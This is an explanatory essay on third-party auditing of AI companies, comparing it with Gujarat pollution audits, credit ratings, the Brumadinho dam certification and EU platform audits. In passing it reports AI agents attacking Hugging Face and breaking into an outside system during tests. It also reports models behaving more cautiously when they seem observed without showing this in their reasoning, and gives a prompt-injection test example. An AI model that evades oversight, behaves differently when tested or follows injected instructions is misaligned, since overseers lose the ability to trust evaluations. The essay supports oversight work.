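In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for the factories most likely to pollute. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed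 false reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of them at random and changed four things for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

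- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the fund paid more for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the technicians' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

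The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the technicians also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports under each system with the factories' actual pollution.

| Final season of the experiment | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
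| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Technicians' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than technicians found a pollutant within its limit (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Here "just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick a number in that range, since it passes without looking too good to be true. Auditors chosen by the factories reported that 93% of particle readings were within the limit, but the technicians found that 59% were above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the 39% figure suggests that some auditors were still making up numbers.

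In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the factories that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore wasn't just a result of better auditors volunteering for the new system. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, but they did it more honestly when the client couldn't replace them and someone might check their work.

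Factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

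The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For factories just above the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

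Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the factory. A reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

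Two comparisons hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at factories outside the new system, perhaps because they realised that technicians might check their work there too. But neither comparison was randomised, so the Gujarat results don't prove that a central fund for AI audits would work on its own.

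### From 473 factories to six AI companies

Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict of interest exists wherever companies hire their own auditors, but they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. AI companies differ from the Gujarat factories in several important ways.

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job, whereas AI has only a handful of evaluators, and they specialise. A lottery that sent SecureBio to look for scheming models and Apollo Research to assess biological weapons risks would produce bad audits. A separate lottery for each subject would avoid this, but with only two or three qualified evaluators in each, conflicts of interest could rule out most of them. Evaluators also need time to learn how an AI company works. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, but this also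 gives the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

Repeat checks are also harder in AI than in emissions testing, where a second technician can put the same instrument in the same chimney. Two AI evaluators may disagree for good reasons. METR said that another expert with its access to Anthropic might have interpreted much of the evidence differently. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching a second team's results, one who noticed something the second team missed could lose it. Repeat checks would work better for narrow findings, such as whether a test environment is offline or how many of 500 fixed prompts get past a filter.

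The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could shut a factory, whereas AI companies' auditors under the White House Accord will report to a board committee. If the pattern in Gujarat holds, more honest reports will change little at an AI company unless somebody is willing to act on them.

A company is more likely to influence an evaluator by limiting the time, the questions or the access than by getting it to invent results, which no one has accused an AI evaluator of doing. Assigning evaluators at random would not by itself remove these limits, since a company could still give the assigned evaluator only four days to test a model.

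### Credit ratings and the Brumadinho dam

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into investments and paid credit rating agencies to grade the risk. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency, as Scholl explains. Banks shopped around this way even though the government had certified the agencies.

Duflo and colleagues mention two studies that make the fee a likely cause of the inflated ratings. In one, researchers found that an agency's team monitoring existing ratings judged these investments more accurately than its team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so people in the agency had better information than its ratings reflected. In the other, researchers compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The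 two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

A certifier can also find a fault and approve the structure anyway. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam for its owner, Vale, in September 2018.

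A dam's factor of safety is the strength holding it up divided by the forces pulling it down. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. According to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019), TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the dam if the waste suddenly started to behave like a liquid. Even that figure depended on unreliable measurements of water pressure.

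TÜV SÜD's employees knew about the danger. BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes an internal email from May 2018 saying that everything suggested the dam wouldn't pass. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recounts that an inquiry later found TÜV SÜD had lowered the required minimum to below its own result, citing a scientific article that wasn't meant to set minimums. TÜV SÜD also attached conditions to its approval, including that there be no explosions nearby, which was unlikely at a mine.

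The inquiry identified a conflict of interest in the way Vale contracted with TÜV SÜD, which had about €4 million of contracts with Vale at and around the site. A firm that refused to certify the dam also risked losing work from Vale. According to court documents described in Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*, Vale hired another firm, Tractebel, for the September certification and went back to TÜV SÜD after Tractebel refused. Prosecutors say in Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* that Vale told Tractebel it would no longer need the firm for regular inspections because of differences over safety criteria.

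TÜV SÜD says its declaration described the dam's condition at the time. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Brazilian prosecutors charged both companies and 16 executives in 2020, and both companies deny that senior officials knew the dam was unsafe. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their own investigation by early 2027.

Brumadinho suggests that technical access alone will not solve the problem of AI auditing. TÜV SÜD's engineers had enough access and skill to calculate that the dam was close to failing. The public needed them to refuse the certificate, but Vale could replace a firm that refused.

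### How AI evaluators depend on companies

AI evaluators are small. METR, which Beth Barnes started alone in 2022, had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (2024). Donors have paid for much of the field, but in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie consider donations unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale they want. An evaluator without enough donations has to sell its services to the companies it evaluates.

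METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or their employees, and it took no payment for investigating how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But it does get free use of the companies' products and access to unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship". A company can decline to show METR its next model, which would be a serious loss for an organisation that exists to study the most advanced models.

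Control over access also lets companies set the terms. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but that it got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the four days. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power."

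Large firms depend less on one AI company's fee, but they may have other business with it. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators. Accenture also works with Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. An evaluator from Accenture might worry that a harsh report would annoy a partner, much as TÜV SÜD's staff may have worried about their other work for Vale.

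People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before founding METR. A former employee knows which records exist and what questions to ask, but Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it, which they often can't sell for some time, and that others may hope for a job there. Former employees don't always favor the company. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside it.

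Donors might influence evaluators too. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best placed to test AI because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An evaluator whose donors expect a catastrophe may have a reason to emphasise danger. METR agreed this autumn that the current risk from Anthropic's models was low, which is some evidence against that worry in METR's case.

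### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A company can also limit what an unpaid evaluator learns by controlling who talks to it. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. He says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

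Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety and security committee that news of the firings had made their former colleagues afraid. The letter also says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

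OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, it also says it found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI says the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

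Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. But few of those outsiders can have seen the evidence. OpenAI may have found a serious leak that it can't describe without making it worse, or it may have used a broad confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. Its public statements fit either explanation.

Both cases could affect evaluators in a similar way. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that a monitoring program was off for two weeks in August, and an Apollo researcher asks a general question about monitoring. The engineer doesn't know what Korbak did wrong, so the safest course is to answer briefly and refer the researcher to the legal department. Apollo could then write an honest report that leaves out the two weeks.

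A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would help, particularly if the board committee had to approve dismissing anyone who had worked closely with an evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Changing who pays the evaluator wouldn't have settled the dispute at OpenAI, because METR wasn't taking the company's money.

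### What each remedy would fix

Most of the proposed remedies change who chooses the auditor, who pays, or who checks the auditor's work. Few change all three.

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice by the board committee | Independent directors | The company | Managers can't replace a critical auditor | Directors also want the company to do well |
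| Conflict-of-interest rules | The company | The company | Side contracts, shareholdings, auditors reviewing their own work | The audit fee itself |
| Pooled fund | The fund | AI companies together | No single company can cut off the money | Each company still controls access |
| Assignment by a third party | A lottery or public body | The company at a fixed price, or a fund | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The shortage of qualified evaluators |
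| Licensed verifiers | The company, from an approved list | The company | Unqualified verifiers | Shopping within the list |
| Public overseer of auditors | The company | The company | Careless or false audits, if the overseer rechecks them | The company's power to change auditors |
| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | Dependence on the company's money | Political pressure; refusal, if testing is voluntary |

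The Accord's signatories could let their board committees choose the safety auditor, as listed companies' audit committees choose the financial auditor. But under the December timetable, the signatories are due to hire auditors before those committees have to meet. Unless a company already has a suitable committee, as OpenAI does, its managers will probably choose the first auditor.

Two people from audit firms asked for conflict-of-interest rules in November. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships with a client before they start, document how they manage conflicts and accept independent reviews of their work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues that a credible market would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would probably gain from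 rules that kept out cheaper rivals, but the rules would still be useful because they would have forced Accenture and Anthropic to explain their other business. In Gujarat, however, auditors still invented readings despite limits on how long they could stay with a client and penalties for lying.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay evaluators and rotate them between companies. Each large AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution that Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 at about $10 million to $50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even $10 million would pay for several audits with access to logs and internal records.

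One model for funding auditors is the original TÜV, an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. TÜV SÜD inherited that tradition, but at Brumadinho it worked under contract to the company whose dam it certified. A pooled fund would avoid that arrangement, but AI companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results, so the payments would probably have to be compulsory.

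Assignment by a third party has the best evidence behind it, but it was tested only in combination with other changes. Since 2015, software in Gujarat has assigned auditors to factories at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits whom. The factories still pay, at a fixed price. This suggests a simpler design for AI, in which companies pay for their own audits but can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. J-PAL's account of Gujarat's statewide scheme gives no figures on whether the scheme's audits are as accurate as those in the experiment.

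Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers resembles one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. According to Scholl, the government in both plans would set safety outcomes and could revoke the licence of a verifier that failed to ensure them.

The two plans differ in what a verifier can do about a company that falls short. Hadfield and Clark, who works at Anthropic, would let the verifier impose meaningful penalties while keeping the company as a client. Scholl objects that Fathom's version lacks this power, so a verifier's main threat would be to withdraw certification, which would mean losing its own income.

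A public overseer could make leniency riskier for auditors by inspecting their work. In 2021, Deborah Raji proposed a board that would certify AI auditors, set their standards and oversee their work. Her plan, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, also included a national incident-reporting system and a right of access to company data. The board would resemble the PCAOB, but the right of access would go further by giving auditors some of the bargaining power they now lack. An overseer that repeated a random share of the auditors' tests would also supply one of the four parts of the Gujarat package. Financial auditing has never adopted the more radical parts of that package. Three former heads of the SEC supported compulsory rotation of auditors in 2002, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

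Government evaluators don't depend on an AI company's fees, but in the United States they still need its cooperation. Trump's voluntary scheme from June lets companies submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release, according to a blog post by Goryachev. A company that expects a bad result can stay out. If testing became compulsory, an administration could exclude evaluators whose politics it distrusts, or go easy on a company it likes.

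Assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee, with a public overseer repeating some of the tests, would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. This would need a law, since no company has an incentive to give up choosing its auditor while its rivals still choose theirs. It would also need tests clear enough for two competent teams to get the same result.

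## Whether AI safety can be written as standards an auditor can test

Two audit teams can be expected to get the same result only if they apply the same rule. Suppose a chipmaker paid $5 million for the inventory in its warehouse but could now sell it for only $3 million. Accounting rules require the company to report the inventory at $3 million. The company's managers didn't write that rule, and any competent auditor will apply it in much the same way.

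AI safety has no agreed standards for an auditor to test against. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) that there is also no universal standard for how much risk is acceptable, so each company decides for itself. The Accord's signatories are due to have minimum standards by the end of January 2027, but they are writing those themselves.

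Ordinary audit firms could check a lot of AI safety if people can write rules for it that are as clear as the one for warehouse stock. Otherwise, a clean audit report will mostly show that a company kept whatever promises it chose to make.

### Five tests for criteria

ISAE 3000 allows a company to write its own criteria, but the practitioner must then judge whether they are suitable. Criteria that come from a law, or from an expert body with an open process, count as suitable unless there is a reason to doubt them. The standard lists five qualities that suitable criteria have and rules out vague descriptions of what someone expects.

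Anthropic's 2025 safety framework contained some clauses that an auditor could test easily and others that would be harder to test. One clause required a full assessment of a model's dangerous abilities once six months of further training and other improvements had built up since the last assessment. Under another, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model's abilities and safeguards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes the second clause as one that a company could make easier to measure.

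| Quality | What suitable criteria do | Reassess after six months of improvements | May ask outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Help readers make a decision | Good: an old assessment may miss new abilities | Poor: the company can ask or not ask |
| Completeness | Leave out nothing that would change the decision | Poor: the clause doesn't say how demanding the tests must be | Poor: it doesn't say when experts are needed |
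| Reliability | Lead different auditors to similar conclusions | Good: auditors can compare two dates | Good, but only because nothing could break the clause |
| Neutrality | Avoid favouring one result | Fair: the company chose the interval but can still fail | Poor: the company always passes |
| Understandability | Make the result clear to readers | Good | Poor: readers may mistake it for a promise |

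The vague clause is easier to audit, since every auditor would agree that the company had complied with it. Other vague clauses would make auditors disagree. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it expected its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially", so an auditor can't tell from that clause which measures to look for.

Optional clauses can also inflate a company's compliance score. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments, of which 25 say only that the company "may" do something. If the company breaks three of the other 15, it can announce that it complied with 37 out of 40, or about 93%, even though it broke a fifth of the commitments it could have broken.

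Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with conditions. For instance, a company could promise that if a model scores above 60% on a certain virology test, two outside virologists will review its safeguards before release. An auditor could check the score, the names and the dates.

### How a compliance review works

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, and how the company applies it, is good enough for the danger. In a May 2025 paper, Homewood and colleagues describe how an outsider might do a compliance review. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews by then.

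The company first has to choose a reviewer. Accounting firms lack expertise in frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research had never done a compliance review. An accounting firm could lead the review and hire an evaluator as a subcontractor, but it may then be unclear who is to blame if they miss something.

The evidence can come from four levels of the company, each giving stronger evidence than the one before but exposing more of the company's secrets. Suppose the company has promised to keep its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. An organisation chart would show who is responsible for this. Internal reports would show whether those people reviewed the safety case every quarter. An interview might reveal that the last review took five minutes, and system logs could show that a safeguard the whole argument depends on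 had been switched off since June.

The reviewer then needs a way to grade the company. One method is to grade each promise as written, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to opinion. A second is to turn each promise into a list of controls that the company either has or doesn't have. For the safety case, Homewood and colleagues list five controls, including two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A third method rates each process on a five-level scale from improvised to best in class, often with the middle level as the target.

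Two auditors are much more likely to agree on whether a company has a list of controls in place than on whether its safety case is "accurate". But the company, or a firm it hires, draws up the list before the review, and the company could have every control on it and still have a safety case that is wrong. The list therefore makes the review more reliable by giving auditors an easier question to answer.

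Finally, the company decides whether to keep the review secret, announce only that it took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. Many technology companies already advertise a security certificate but show the underlying report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In the paper's "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes and grades the framework as written. The company then announces that the review took place, but doesn't delay any release because of the findings. Homewood and colleagues consider this or a somewhat more ambitious version realistic for a first review. Their most comprehensive version adds technical experts, logs, a detailed list of controls and a yearly public summary. A company could describe either the minimalist or the most comprehensive version as an independent compliance review.

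### Passing with a weak framework

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the test is 20 questions from a textbook. If staff run the test on time and file the results, a compliance reviewer will correctly report that the company kept its promise, even though the test would miss almost any dangerous ability.

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues separates these two matters, so the textbook test could earn an F for credibility and an A for compliance. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and three concern whether the company is likely to follow it. The other two cover transparency and outside scrutiny.

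Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, so two graders may give the same framework different grades. They suggest that experts could grade a framework, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then grade it again. That may bring the grades closer together, but it still takes far more judgment than applying an accounting rule to value warehouse stock. Reviews of whether a framework is adequate therefore address the more important question, but their results are less reliable.

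Publishing only compliance results could reward weak frameworks. A company that promised ten tests and ran nine would have to explain a failure, while a rival that promised two and ran both would get a clean report. Both companies might then promise fewer tests the following year.

A company can also change the framework before the reviewer arrives. Anthropic's original 2023 framework set a three-month interval between assessments. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of assessments three days late, and its new framework extended the interval to six months. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which is a sensible reason. But a reviewer who worked only from the new text would not have reported a five-month gap, even though it would have broken the old rule.

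Accountants have a partial solution to this problem. Under international accounting rules, a company that chooses to change an accounting method normally has to explain why and recalculate its earlier figures by the new method. A safety auditor could similarly test an AI company against the framework in force at the start of the year, then list every later change that made the framework easier to pass.

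### What the certificates on offer would say

Companies can also buy assurance against criteria they didn't write. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls, such as those that protect customers' data, against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. In 2025, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that donates to AVERI, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

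| Certificate or report | What it can tell a reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a system for managing AI, with policies, responsibilities and reviews | Whether any particular model or agent behaves safely |
| SOC 2, type 2 | The company's general controls worked over a stated period | Risks that are specific to AI agents |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent had the required controls and went through hostile tests | The company's other agents, and changes since the last test |

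AIUC-1 comes closest to what technical auditors want. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, auditors review an agent's code, settings and logs, while AIUC tests it with thousands of hostile prompts. A tester could hide an instruction in a customer's email telling a refund agent to pay a stranger. If the agent pays, its safeguard has failed, regardless of the company's written policy. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.

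A company seeking AIUC-1 certification chooses which agent to submit, and the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, adds that the company can satisfy some controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

AIUC also has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified companies can buy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps clients fix gaps before their tests. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage AIUC has insured. That is a better incentive than an ordinary auditor has, but it is weaker for harm the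 insurance doesn't cover.

In October 2026 the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, announced a partnership with AIUC on a certification for the business risks of AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai, whose firm was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 (Schellman, 2026), calls the combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 a promising step. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

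None of these schemes was designed mainly for the dangers that arise while a company trains a frontier model. AIUC-1 certifies agents that companies sell or use, so it wouldn't have covered the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO 42001 certification, and a year later one of its models broke into an outside system during a test. The certificate may still have been correct, since a company can have a well-organised system for managing AI and connect a test environment to the internet by mistake.

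### The European platform audits

The closest large trial of auditing open-ended safety duties is the EU's Digital Services Act, whose rules apply to social networks, online shops and search engines, among others. Article 37 requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

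Some of the duties are specific, but Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. Platforms have a lot of freedom in how they do this, much as AI companies do with their safety frameworks. Three of the four largest accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

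The results come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Auditors' conclusions on individual duties | 2024 (19 services) | 2025 (23 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall conclusion, and only one, the pornography site Stripchat, got a fully positive one. Services most often failed the duty to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision, with 43% failing it.

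The results for the open-ended duties were different. In the first round, only X received a negative conclusion on systemic risk. Auditors gave no opinion on parts of those duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Two researchers who studied the reports think the auditors hardly examined how well platforms managed systemic risks, though most platforms may have managed them better than their notifications.

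*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a safeguard. Platforms must also assess their risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In at least three audits, the auditor recommended clearer policies on when to do this. To name a feature that should have had an assessment, the auditor would have had to decide what "critical" meant.

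Auditors also avoided defining other terms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's report on Facebook copied the text of the law as its criteria and added the company's own definitions where available. Under its contract with Facebook's parent, Meta, EY gave no opinions on how to interpret the law, and its report left Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Facebook itself chose what may be reasonable thresholds, deciding that handling a complaint in a "timely" way meant within 72 hours and that users posted illegal content "frequently" if they did so seven times in a year.

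In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the service's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar exclusions in other reports. An AI safety audit with the same exclusion would have very little left to examine.

The auditors who gave no opinion on systemic risk pointed out that the European Commission was already investigating those platforms and might have evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group that includes the big audit firms had recommended giving no opinion in such cases. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this, and Albert thinks the firms feared the Commission would later contradict them. The public therefore got no conclusion in the cases with the most reason for doubt.

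X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, showed that auditors could do more. The law requires platforms to write their terms in clear language, so FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and published the benchmark it used. It also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI thought X should also have assessed it as a possible source of risk.

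X didn't carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, and it hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, X received a negative overall conclusion because of the number of open investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall conclusion for the same reason. Criteria that were reliable in ISAE 3000's sense should not produce such different results in similar cases.

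The audits still had some value. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* calls the first risk assessments and audits the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. The reports are also public, so anyone can debate whether 72 hours is quick enough.

### Whether standards can keep up with the models

Defenders of auditing reply that accounting standards also started out incomplete and improved through use. American accountants began issuing formal bulletins on accounting methods in 1939, and an independent board took over the work only in 1973. Zeltser similarly expects a new certificate to gain credibility over several cycles, as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask. On this view, auditors have to use imperfect criteria to find out which ones work.

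The European audits offer some support for this. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children, which is too vague to test. About three years later, in July 2025, the Commission published guidelines that an auditor could check. They say, for example, that platforms should not rely on children to state their own age and should turn off location tracking by default. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that these guidelines will shape later audits, although they aren't binding.

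But AI models, unlike stock in a warehouse, change while people discuss how to assess them. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, about ten major models would come out during a three-year wait. A test can also stop working even if nobody changes it. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they seemed to be talking to. The models tended to be more cautious with AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person. If a standard required a fixed test, a model might pass partly because it behaved better for the tester.

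Some rules would go out of date much more slowly than others. "Test environments must be offline" and "agents must not be able to edit their own logs" would have been good rules in 2024 and probably still will be in 2030. A pass mark on a biology test might be useless by the time the next model is released. A workable standard could therefore keep the lasting rules in one document and the tests and pass marks in another that is updated every few months.

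Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board to do this kind of updating. They argue that publishing more audit standards isn't enough and can do harm, because it adds to a collection of inconsistent standards that companies ignore. Their board would be responsible for auditing methods, and its audits would cover a model's whole development as well as the finished product. They cite precedents from fields such as aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting.

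Financial reporting has accounting standards, which tell a company how to value its inventory, and auditing standards, which tell an auditor how to check the value. AI safety lacks both. A board that wrote only auditing methods would tell an auditor how to test a safeguard against jailbreaks but not how many successful jailbreaks are too many. Gadinis's proposed board would address the second question by setting the standard that companies have to meet.

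Standards boards are also slow. The IAASB published its revised fraud standard about 17 months before the start of the first accounting periods it covers. Four or five major AI models could come out in that time. Aviation regulators can act much faster, and sometimes order airlines to inspect a part before an aircraft's next flight. But airlines have to obey those orders by law, whereas a private board's urgent update would bind only the companies that had agreed to follow it. The Accord's signatories could agree to this in the minimum standards they are writing now. For example, they could promise to adopt the board's updates within 30 days and leave most of the board's seats to people who don't work for them.

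## Whether boards act on what auditors tell them

Suppose an AI company's safety auditor finds that the monitoring program can't read the logs of a new agent. The company plans to release the agent in two weeks, and fixing the program would take two months. Even if the auditor applied the right standard and reached the right conclusion, the agent will be released on schedule unless the directors understand why the gap matters and have both the power and a reason to delay the release.

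Scott Kupor and other officials expect the threat of lawsuits to give directors a reason to act on what auditors tell them. Whether it does depends mainly on the law in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

### How shareholders sue directors for poor oversight

In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved the settlement of a lawsuit against the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He thought a claim that directors had failed in this duty might be the hardest kind to win in corporate law. Under the test that Delaware's Supreme Court adopted ten years later, directors breach the duty if they never set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore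 it.

Shareholders have to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it anyway. The claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to bring it. To get around the board, shareholders must convince a judge that the directors couldn't make that decision impartially. They need specific facts before they can question witnesses or demand emails, and most claims fail at this stage.

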